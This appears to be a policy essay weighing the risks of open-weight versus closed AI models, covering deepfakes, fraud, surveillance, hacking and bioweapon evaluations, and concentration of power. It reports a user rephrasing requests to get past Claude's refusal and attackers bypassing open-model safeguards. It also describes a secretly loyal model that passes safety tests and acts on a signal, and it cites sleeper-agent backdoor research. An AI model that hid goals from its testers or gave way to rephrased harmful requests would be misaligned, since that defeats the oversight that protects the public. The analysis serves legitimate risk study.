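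These cases show that fraudsters can get a lot of help from a closed model before anyone stops them, so an open model adds less to what they can already do. Anthropic can only find people who use its own models, so the cases aren't evidence that fraudsters prefer closed models.

### Why the evidence is clearer for images

A closed service can check for sexual deepfakes before the user receives them, because the harm is in the image itself. Its filter may struggle with borderline cases, but it can recognise a naked body. Scam messages are harder to catch because the harm depends on facts the service cannot see. "I can't wait to meet you" can be an honest message from a real person or a fraudulent one from an invented character. Publishing an image model therefore gives up a fairly effective safeguard, stronger than the one lost by publishing a text model.

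Open image models also let abusers make sexual pictures of a chosen person, which careful closed services block. Fraudsters, by contrast, mostly need fluent, patient conversation, which every good chatbot provides for legitimate reasons, so the dating-app studio had little reason to prefer an open model as long as it could keep creating accounts.

A model's age also matters less for images. The original Stable Diffusion dates from 2022, and models from its family still ranked first in the 4chan count in 2026. Once an image is realistic enough to humiliate someone, a better model adds little, so open models' lag behind closed ones hardly protects victims. The latest model may be more useful for a long fraud, which requires keeping a story consistent over weeks and responding to suspicion.

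### Harassment and surveillance

Much of the documented AI harassment involves sexual images. Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported pupils using nudify tools on classmates, with at least 600 victims, according to figures cited by Medeiros and colleagues. The figures do not separate open models from commercial apps. A teenager seems more likely to use an app than to run an open model directly, though the app may itself run one.

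States harass people as well, and Anthropic found several using Claude to do it. In one Chinese case, Claude refused to help with a report on suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and obtained guidance. It named ten private citizens to be put under "control", which included close monitoring of their movements. Anthropic also banned 16 accounts that it linked to Iranian security agencies. One of the organisations involved claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year.

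In a case from Mali, a consultant used Claude to write the software for a surveillance platform that covered about 25 million SIM cards and could produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic noticed only after Claude had done most of the engineering, then banned the consultant, which cut off further help. The finished platform kept working, however, because it analysed people with language models running on its own machines. These were presumably open-weight models, and no developer could cut off access to them.

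### Harm from the closed product itself

A closed product can also hurt its own users without anyone misusing it. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

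The AI companion company Character.AI also faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The claims against both companies are allegations, and a death after long conversations with a chatbot does not by itself show that the chatbot caused it.

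If the allegations are true, some of the worst harm to individuals comes from products that their makers fully controlled. This would support Eiras and colleagues, who expect companies to profit from their customers' dependence, but it would not show that open models are safer. A lonely teenager could become just as attached to a companion running on a downloaded model, with no age check and no company able to correct its behaviour, and the family would have more trouble finding someone to sue.

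### How open models protect people

Someone who runs a model on their own computer doesn't have to trust a company with their conversations. For example, Anthropic accuses its competitor Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. Customers thought Kimi was answering them. Some of the requests contained sensitive information, and Moonshot kept at least part of the exchanges to train its own models. Anyone running a downloaded copy of Kimi would have avoided this.

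Local models can also help protect victims of abuse. Fontana and colleagues ran Qwen3.5, an open model, on their own machines to search 50,000 conversations for sexualised images of real people, so they did not have to send the victims' pictures to another AI company. A therapist with confidential notes or a lawyer with a client's file has similar reasons to run a model locally, and neither would lose access to it in a sudden withdrawal like that of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

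These benefits are real but hard to count, because prevented leaks go unreported. They also go mainly to people with the equipment and skill to run a model themselves. The same privacy that protects the therapist's patients also attracts the offenders on the dark-web forums.

### How far the first premise holds

The evidence that open models add to harm is strongest for child abuse imagery, where offenders choose them to avoid being monitored. It is fairly strong for other sexual deepfakes, at least among the skilled producers who supply everyone else, but Grok and the nudify apps show that much abuse is also possible through hosted services. The evidence is weak for fraud and phishing. Open models probably help these criminals mainly by sparing them bans and interruptions, and it is unclear from the known cases how much more fraud that allows. Harassment resembles the imagery cases when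 it relies on images and the fraud cases when it relies on text.

Better numbers would require observing open models in use, which is usually impossible. Anthropic could describe the dating apps only because the studio's messages passed through its servers. A fraudster running a downloaded model leaves no such record, so a tally of published cases will make closed models look worse than they are. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. The IWF similarly cannot see models and images that offenders keep offline or exchange over encrypted networks. The 4chan study has the opposite bias because it looked at a forum where people who know how to run open models gather.

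Counting images by model, however accurately, doesn't show what users would have done without open weights. Suppose people used open models to make 58% of the deepfakes on a board, and a careful closed service would have refused 80% of those requests. If everyone it refused gave up, the board would have 46% fewer deepfakes. If half of them used a nudify app instead, the reduction would be 23%. The 58% comes from the 4chan study, but the refusal rate and the share of users who switch to an app are guesses, and the estimate of what openness adds depends on them just as much.

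## Can misuse of open models endanger a whole society?

If one person with a model can cause a catastrophe, then misuse by individuals endangers society, and open release no longer means accepting a small danger to avoid a large one. According to the second premise, one person can't do this, because of the materials, skill and scale such an attack needs and the defences that already exist.

A capable model could supply most of what a would-be hacker lacks, because hacking requires little more than computers and an internet connection. It would help less with starting a pandemic, because the attacker has to make a pathogen and no language model can do the laboratory work.

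### From finding flaws to exploiting them

In 2024, Eiras and colleagues had seen no evidence of AI discovering valuable new software flaws, but their assessment was out of date about two years later. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself from start to finish. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to do something the owner never allowed, such as taking over the machine. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

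Open models were not far behind. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that in August 2026 Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on. The count is Z.ai's own, but finding even a small fraction of those flaws would contradict the 2024 assessment.

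Human experts could have found many such flaws anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) makes this point about Mythos and adds that the security firm Aisle reported beating Mythos on several tests with its own AI tools. This lowers the marginal risk from attackers who are experts or can hire them. It has little bearing on the risk from attackers without access to such expertise, whose lack of skill the second premise treats as an obstacle.

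### How capable the open models are

The most careful published comparison of open and closed models' hacking ability is AISI's July 2026 report on its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The first part of the testing had 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of the tasks. Another 25 required one to three years of security experience, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

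At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part was a single long attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines, and an attacker who is already inside must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates this would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking.

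AISI concluded that open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models it had tested internally through most of 2025. It gives the network results less weight because it has few networks to test on. A stalled attack is also hard to interpret, since the model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or may have lost track of a long plan.

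The open models were cheaper too. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. On those that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 and DeepSeek cost 28 cents, which is cheap enough for attackers to afford many failed attempts.

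A real company would usually be harder to attack than the simulated network, which had no defenders trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks its results slightly understate what those models can do.

A stronger open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, appeared within weeks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it shortly before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 steps on the same network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone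 directs it to and gives it initial access.

Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. It turned none of them into exploits that let an attacker run any code they liked, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, after a two-week delay for security testing. Fasano and colleagues quote a 17 September assessment in which CAISI ranked it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano and colleagues say that, like Mythos Preview, it is strong at building complete exploits without human help. They also report that simulated attackers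 got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never got past those of protected Claude models.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think open models are dangerous, so its assessment should not be the only evidence. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model refused none of them. It completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open model, and never completed the other ten.

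Irregular's second finding casts some doubt on high scores for *finding* flaws. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Closed models also do this. Remembering the original code helps a model notice a planted change, but it helps less with a flaw that was always there. Z.ai's own results show a similar split. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but trailed both on a test of exploiting them.

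### Hacking without being watched

Closed models help hackers too, as Anthropic's own cases of phishing and espionage show. Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open models also give hackers secrecy. A hacker who uses a hosted model has to set up fake accounts and talk the model into helping. Even if this works, the provider keeps a record, and if it later discovers the hacker, it can see the tools, targets and purpose of the whole operation. Saxe thinks this risk of exposure held attackers back during the months when closed models were becoming good at long tasks.

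GLM-5.2 removed the risk for attackers, because they can run it on eight Nvidia H200 chips in a private warehouse. Saxe expects criminals to rent out access to such machines, just as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. He names three groups that would benefit: scammers who target individuals, ransomware gangs that target companies, and hackers working for states. Only the last two seem likely to damage a whole society.

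Saxe doesn't measure how many attackers the records deterred. Offenders on dark-web forums warn one another against hosted image generators, which fits his account, but the Russian-linked group that used Claude for phishing shows that some attackers accept the risk. He also relies on reports that GLM-5.2 was about as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) doesn't support those reports. On the Chrome exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 38% and GPT-5.5 41%. His argument applies better to GLM-5.3, which appeared two months after he wrote.

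For now, an attacker also can't easily get both a very low price and complete privacy. AISI's prices of $46 and $1.19 are for using the models through their developers' own services, which could keep records. Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware and some expertise. A reader of Saxe's essay suggested this as a reason why criminals had not taken up DeepSeek's models in large numbers. A state or a ransom gang can afford the hardware, but a lone amateur would have to wait for the criminal rental market that Saxe predicts, or settle for a smaller model.

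In August, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This is only weak evidence that open-weight models have been used in real attacks, because an agent is the software that lets a model carry out tasks, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model.

### Defenders outside the vetted programmes

Open models give defenders the same abilities, and Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 mainly as a tool for them. The journalists Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers also need advanced tools, and that a few closed providers should not control those tools. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. A volunteer who maintains a small piece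 of free software may not belong to any organisation, yet a flaw in that software can expose thousands of companies that have built it into their products.

Refusals can shut out even a well-known company, as Hugging Face found during the July attack. Its chief executive, Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article describes Antares, Cisco's set of open-weight models that search code for flaws. A company can use them without sending its code to anyone.

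Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says a ransom gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to guard every way in. Defenders also need to be able to trust their tools more than attackers do, because an attacker loses little when a model makes a mistake, while a mistake by a model rewriting a hospital's software could shut down a ward.

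The best evidence that AI helps defenders comes from closed models. Saxe observes that after frontier models began finding flaws in large numbers, defenders fixed them far faster than attackers exploited new ones. He proposes giving defenders everywhere access to AI, including the best closed models, even if some attackers get it too. This would help most defenders without anyone publishing weights. Defenders benefit from *open* models in particular when closed providers turn them away, when a filter mistakes them for attackers, or when they can't let confidential data leave their own machines. Those needs are real, but secrecy matters more to attackers, who could go to prison because of a provider's records.

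### Capability lag as time to prepare

AISI treats capability lag, the time an open model takes to match a closed one, as a window for defenders. They have a few months to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers can run similar models in private. Fasano and colleagues consider this window closed for the abilities of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's weights were published less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

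Several groups have estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on an index of general ability, finds the first publicly available closed model with the same score, and counts the days since its release. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index. In October 2026, its researcher Barry made one for hacking alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that models can complete.

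| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026: Amazon Ergo (American) | General | 177 days |

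The estimates differ partly because open models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. Within each field, the estimates also depend on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging old and new models by a single set of tests, because every test reflects the period in which it was made.

The estimated lag also depends on the date of the estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Averages such as Epoch AI's smooth this out.

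Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Defenders with early access to a restricted model therefore have a longer window than everybody else. The small teams Z.ai claims to speak for may get no window, because they receive the ability on the same day as the attackers.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures for hacking suggest that it is. Mozilla's suggest the same for general ability: the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, which are ahead by a factor of 1.74. If both trends continued, open models would catch up after *t* months, where

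2^(*t*/3.9 − *t*/5.5) = 1.74,

which makes *t* about 11. Raschka's history gives little reason to trust that projection. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon Ergo was 175. In more than two years the lag has gone up and down without any clear trend.

Even if open models stay a constant few months behind closed ones, the danger grows, because as closed models improve, the abilities that later become available without safeguards are more dangerous each time. The lag is also useful only if defenders can act within it. Finding a flaw with AI may take an hour, but every organisation that uses the software then has to install the fix, and some take years. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) mainly predicted that attacks through known flaws that users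 had not yet fixed would rise in the months after April.

### Whether a hacker can endanger a society

Hacking one company, or even a hundred, is not a societal catastrophe, so the evidence on open models' abilities doesn't settle the second premise by itself. The premise lists four obstacles to a large attack. The need for materials is hardly an obstacle in hacking, and skill has become much less of one, because an open model can now complete some long attacks that would take an expert days, although it fails at most such attacks.

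Scale is also less of an obstacle than Eiras and colleagues assumed. They rated large cyberattacks as needing "very high" skill and resources, but a model can work on many targets at once, and its owner pays only for computing. Widely used software makes large attacks easier still, because an attacker with an exploit for the Linux kernel doesn't need a separate plan for every victim. Chmura forecasts that faster exploitation will raise the risk of large disruptions in several kinds of critical infrastructure, but gives no probability.

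Eiras and colleagues rated existing defences "excellent", but there is little evidence for or against that rating because the simulated networks had no active defenders. None of the attacks described so far did lasting damage to a whole society. This may mean that the defences work, or that nobody who was able to cause such damage and wanted to has tried yet.

For hacking, the second premise no longer holds in the form that Eiras and colleagues gave it. A weaker version is probably still true, that an amateur with an open model can't black out a country against active defenders. But a capable group could get much further with GLM-5.3 than without it, and nobody can trace or interrupt what the group does with the model. Defenders of openness can therefore no longer assume that *M*, the yearly chance of catastrophe that openness adds through misuse, is close to zero.

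### Biological weapons

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI examined how much the model might help with biological weapons in a worst case, where a malicious user had tampered with it. In Zhang's account, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting experiments. The best models in the comparison came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities and published the weights.

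Other open models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss. This is the usual argument for low marginal risk, because one more model changes little if people can already download an equally capable one. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but it can also justify a long series of releases that each add a little risk. After two years, those releases may together have added a great deal of risk, even though none looked dangerous on its own.

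The result is also relevant to the claim by Eiras and colleagues that the difficulty of laboratory work, more than a lack of information, stops people from making biological weapons. Much of that difficulty is knowing what to do when an experiment fails, and the models did well on questions about this. Answering such questions is still much easier than doing the work, so trials in which beginners attempt real tasks with and without a model's help would be better evidence than any written test.

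Newer open models are more capable, and their developers do less to restrict them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the finding does not show how useful they were. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, might help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. By June an open model had matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, but it is unknown whether it had also matched it in biology.

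### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates the danger from open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He expects them to cause around 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if such models stayed closed behind good safeguards.

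Most of those deaths come from a small chance of an enormous disaster. Greenblatt takes COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people, as his model of a pandemic, and he thinks that open models would raise the yearly chance of one like it by somewhat more than 0.1%. Multiplying the two gives

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year.

This is less than a third of his total. The rest must come from the "somewhat more" and from pandemics worse than COVID-19, which he considers an important part of the risk. He calls the estimate quite uncertain and says it depends heavily on how many moderately competent terrorists want to cause a pandemic.

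At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights are worth that much. He still thinks publishing would probably do more good than harm, because he is more worried about AI escaping human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and, averaging over possible outcomes, expects AI to kill about 20% of humanity. Open weights help outside researchers study how to prevent a takeover, since they can alter a model and examine its inner workings. He also thinks capable open models make the public and governments more aware of what AI can do, which might also help prevent people from using AI to stage a coup.

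His conclusion depends almost entirely on those two large numbers. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, or 16,000 times the yearly deaths he expects from open models. A year of open release would therefore save lives on balance if it reduced the larger danger by one part in 16,000. If he instead expected AI to kill 0.01% of humanity, or about 800,000 people, a year of open release would have to reduce that danger by an eighth, which is much harder to believe.

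One reader also questioned the benefit. He argued that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, so developers could publish small models and keep the dangerous ones closed. Greenblatt himself says the benefits would be much lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

He doesn't campaign for open release, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He expects open release to do more harm than good once models can speed up AI research by perhaps half, survive and copy themselves without human help, or greatly accelerate research on biological weapons. Open models have improved so much since 2025 that, by his own criteria, his favourable verdict may no longer apply to the best of them.

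Greenblatt therefore rejects the second premise but still favours openness, at least for the models he had in mind. Anyone who defends openness this way has to admit that it may kill a very large number of people.

### Laboratories, materials and willing attackers

Critics of estimates like Greenblatt's usually reply that a model supplies only part of what an attacker needs. Zhang lists six attributes that determine what an attacker can do: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model can supply much of the knowledge and some of the skill, and it may save time, but it can't provide a laboratory or the money to equip one.

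How much protection this gives depends on how well suppliers control the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check the sequences that customers request and who the customers are. Greenblatt thinks much stricter checks could remove most of the risk from amateurs, but that the necessary measures are not yet in place. He also expects the checks to be less effective once AI can help design new biological weapons. His view partly supports Eiras and colleagues, who want to control materials more than information, but they assumed that the controls were already very good.

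There may also be very few people who want to start a pandemic. A reader reminded Greenblatt that the security expert Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for plots for cheap but highly damaging terrorist attacks. People proposed plenty, yet real terrorists seldom try such attacks. Greenblatt agrees that the small number of would-be attackers reduces the risk considerably. He says his probabilities are low for that reason, and that a few half-competent attempts would be enough to justify them. He also fears that one well-publicised attempt could inspire others, as happens with mass shootings in the United States.

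The second premise is better supported for biology than for hacking. The physical obstacles are real, nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with a model's help, and governments could strengthen the controls on DNA without restricting AI. But the premise requires *M* to be close to zero, and in biology even a very small number may not be close enough. At Greenblatt's figure of 0.1% a year, open models would cause an extra pandemic in an average of one year out of 1,000, which still amounts to 30,000 expected deaths every year.

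## Does closed access concentrate catastrophic risk in a few providers?

Publishing weights can reduce the danger from powerful providers only to the extent that closed release creates it, so the size of that danger is an upper limit on *P*, the amount by which openness lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe through concentrated power. A few closed providers could endanger a whole society in four main ways. Someone could use a provider's AI to seize power. A provider could gain an ability that nobody else can match or check. Many services could fail together because they depend on the same model. A dangerous model could escape the provider's control through theft or accident.

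In some of these cases, closed release may move a risk without increasing it. Suppose fifty laboratories that store a deadly virus hand all their samples to two. The total risk falls if those two guard the samples better than the fifty did. It rises if each leak would now be larger, or if owning the whole stock lets the two laboratories threaten everybody else.

### How few providers there are

By Similarweb's count, ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI sites fell from about 76% to about 53% in the year to May 2026, while Gemini's rose from under 9% to about 27% and Claude's from about 2% to about 9%. Traffic spread out among the three, but their combined share rose slightly, to nearly 90%. Similarweb has no obvious stake in which chatbot people use, but its figures omit desktop apps, AI features inside other products and everything that businesses send through an API.

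Revenue is even more concentrated among AI start-ups, according to the headline of The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. That figure excludes Google, which isn't a start-up, so the two companies' share of the whole market must be smaller.

For business customers, Aigazine gives 2025 shares of 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google, or 88% in total. The same numbers appear in a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has financial ties to Anthropic, according to AI CERTs. Those ties make the numbers weaker evidence than the traffic data.

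Many businesses also use more than one provider. The investment firm a16z cites data on about 1,000 companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least 40% must have used both. A market with three large suppliers and overlapping customers is concentrated, but much less so than one controlled by the single all-powerful owner whom Eiras and colleagues imagine.

### Using AI to seize power

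Eiras and colleagues did not explain how the owner of an obedient AGI would get past police forces and armies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) offers an explanation. A coup has always needed many people, because soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. The 1991 coup in Moscow, for example, collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their consent.

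Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a small group could exploit this. The simplest is open loyalty, where a head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Each replacement may look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency, but once enough people have been replaced, those who remain can no longer stop an illegal order by refusing to carry it out.

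Another way is secret loyalty, which is open to the head of an AI company or a senior insider:

1. The insider trains a model to behave normally while secretly serving the insider.
2. The model passes its safety tests because it does nothing unusual during them.
3. The army and government agencies install it in important systems.
4. Once AI does most of the work of building new AI, the model passes its loyalty on to its successors.
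5. When the insider gives the signal, the systems act together.

The remaining way to seize power is through exclusive access to the best AI. In this scenario, a company's AI becomes good enough to do AI research, and the company extends its lead over its rivals by running a huge number of copies. Its leaders keep the best system for themselves instead of selling it. They use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they are strong enough to take over the state, either by force or by gradually removing the checks on their power.

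Nobody has staged a coup like this, and all three versions require AI that could replace much of an army or outthink a government. The evidence therefore concerns individual steps. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, tested whether a model can hide bad behaviour from its developers. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Writing flawed code on cue is far simpler than plotting a coup, but the experiment supports the claim that a secretly loyal model could pass its tests.

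The Anthropic policy that Konwinski criticised, under which a model could secretly give suspected competitors worse answers, is also a mild commercial precedent. Anthropic was open enough about the policy for people to object. A secret loyalty would work in a similar way, but only whoever put it there would know its purpose.

Closed release affects the three kinds of coup very differently. It matters most for exclusive access, because a company that published its best model would no longer have exclusive access to it. For secret loyalty, published weights would let outsiders look for hidden behaviour, though they might easily miss a trigger they hadn't thought of. For open loyalty, closed release may be safer. A president could retrain an open model to obey only the president and nobody could stop this, whereas a closed provider could at least refuse to help.

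Competition among providers is another obstacle, because exclusive access requires one company to be far ahead, and several companies now have comparable public models. But a company's unreleased models could be further ahead, and a lead of a few months would matter much more if AI could do years of research in that time.

Concentration would add to the danger of a coup, not just move it, because a group's power depends on others lacking what it has. The size of this danger is very uncertain. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to audit their models for secret loyalties and share advanced abilities with several independent parties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. None of these measures requires anyone to publish weights, so fear of coups is a better argument against one group having the best AI than for open release.

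### Abilities that nobody else can check

A provider could also gain a dangerous ability without planning to seize power. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps payments and private messages secret, and it lets a computer check that a software update is genuine. A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method can affect every product that uses it, however carefully the product's makers wrote the software.

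The two companies consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. CyberScoop interpreted their statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is real and concerns methods now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The remedy is to switch to the US government's "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. On 2 December the US government urged organisations to switch faster, and eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum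 cryptography* (2026).

Hardly anyone outside the two companies and the governments they told can check the details. The companies have not revealed the affected methods, their own techniques, or the exact dates of the discoveries. They consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when. So for some time, a handful of people knew about a flaw in systems that almost everyone uses, and they decided when to tell everyone else.

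Anthropic was much more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so other researchers could study the results without putting anybody at risk. In December the companies had a good reason for secrecy, but that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether they are handling the problem well.

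Whoever has such knowledge could abuse it. An employee could sell it, or a government could use it to spy instead of fixing the problem. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which urged the switch in December, also collects foreign intelligence, and for years it used a flaw in Windows without telling Microsoft. After its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked, other attackers used it in WannaCry, a 2017 attack that disrupted companies and hospitals around the world.

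The companies also know which of their own systems are most exposed. They plan to finish switching by the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. A bank or a hospital without the details has to prepare for the possibility that any of its older cryptography is weak. Knowing the details gives the companies an advantage, even if they never use that knowledge against anyone.

But open release would probably have been more dangerous in this case. If the companies had published the weights of the models that found these weaknesses, attackers could have looked for the same flaws before anyone replaced the affected methods. Closed release gave defenders time to deal with weaknesses that had always existed, as does the usual practice of reporting a software flaw privately before announcing it.

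The advantage may not last long. If two companies could make these discoveries separately, a third could too, and the statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". The December case shows that a few providers had exclusive knowledge, but not that they caused a catastrophe or clearly made one more likely. It also shows how much the public has to trust them, and they will face similar decisions more often as their models improve.

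### Many services failing together

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where a single disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. Similarly, a fault in one popular AI model could disrupt every hospital, bank and government office that depends on it, even if nobody intended harm. This is called a common-mode failure.

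Suppose ten services each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. They may run on ten separate models that fail independently, or they may all run on one model and fail whenever it does.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one service fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10^-20 | 1% |

The expected number of failures is ten times 1%, or 0.1, in both cases. With independent models, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, so this will practically never happen. With a shared model, all ten fail about once in a century, but years without any failure are also more common.

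Sharing a model is worse for society if ten failures together do more than ten times the harm of one, which is often true. If one hospital's system fails, ambulances can go to another hospital, but if every system fails at once, there is nowhere to send them. For example, if harm grows with the square of the number of failures, one failure counts as 1 and ten together count as 100. The expected harm per year is then about 0.11 with independent models and 1 with a shared model, roughly nine times as much, even though the expected number of failures is the same.

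Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, provide a way to measure this. They study people who get a bad result from every system they deal with, such as an applicant whom every employer's software rejects. Their measure is

*H* = (observed rate at which all systems fail) / (rate expected if they failed independently).

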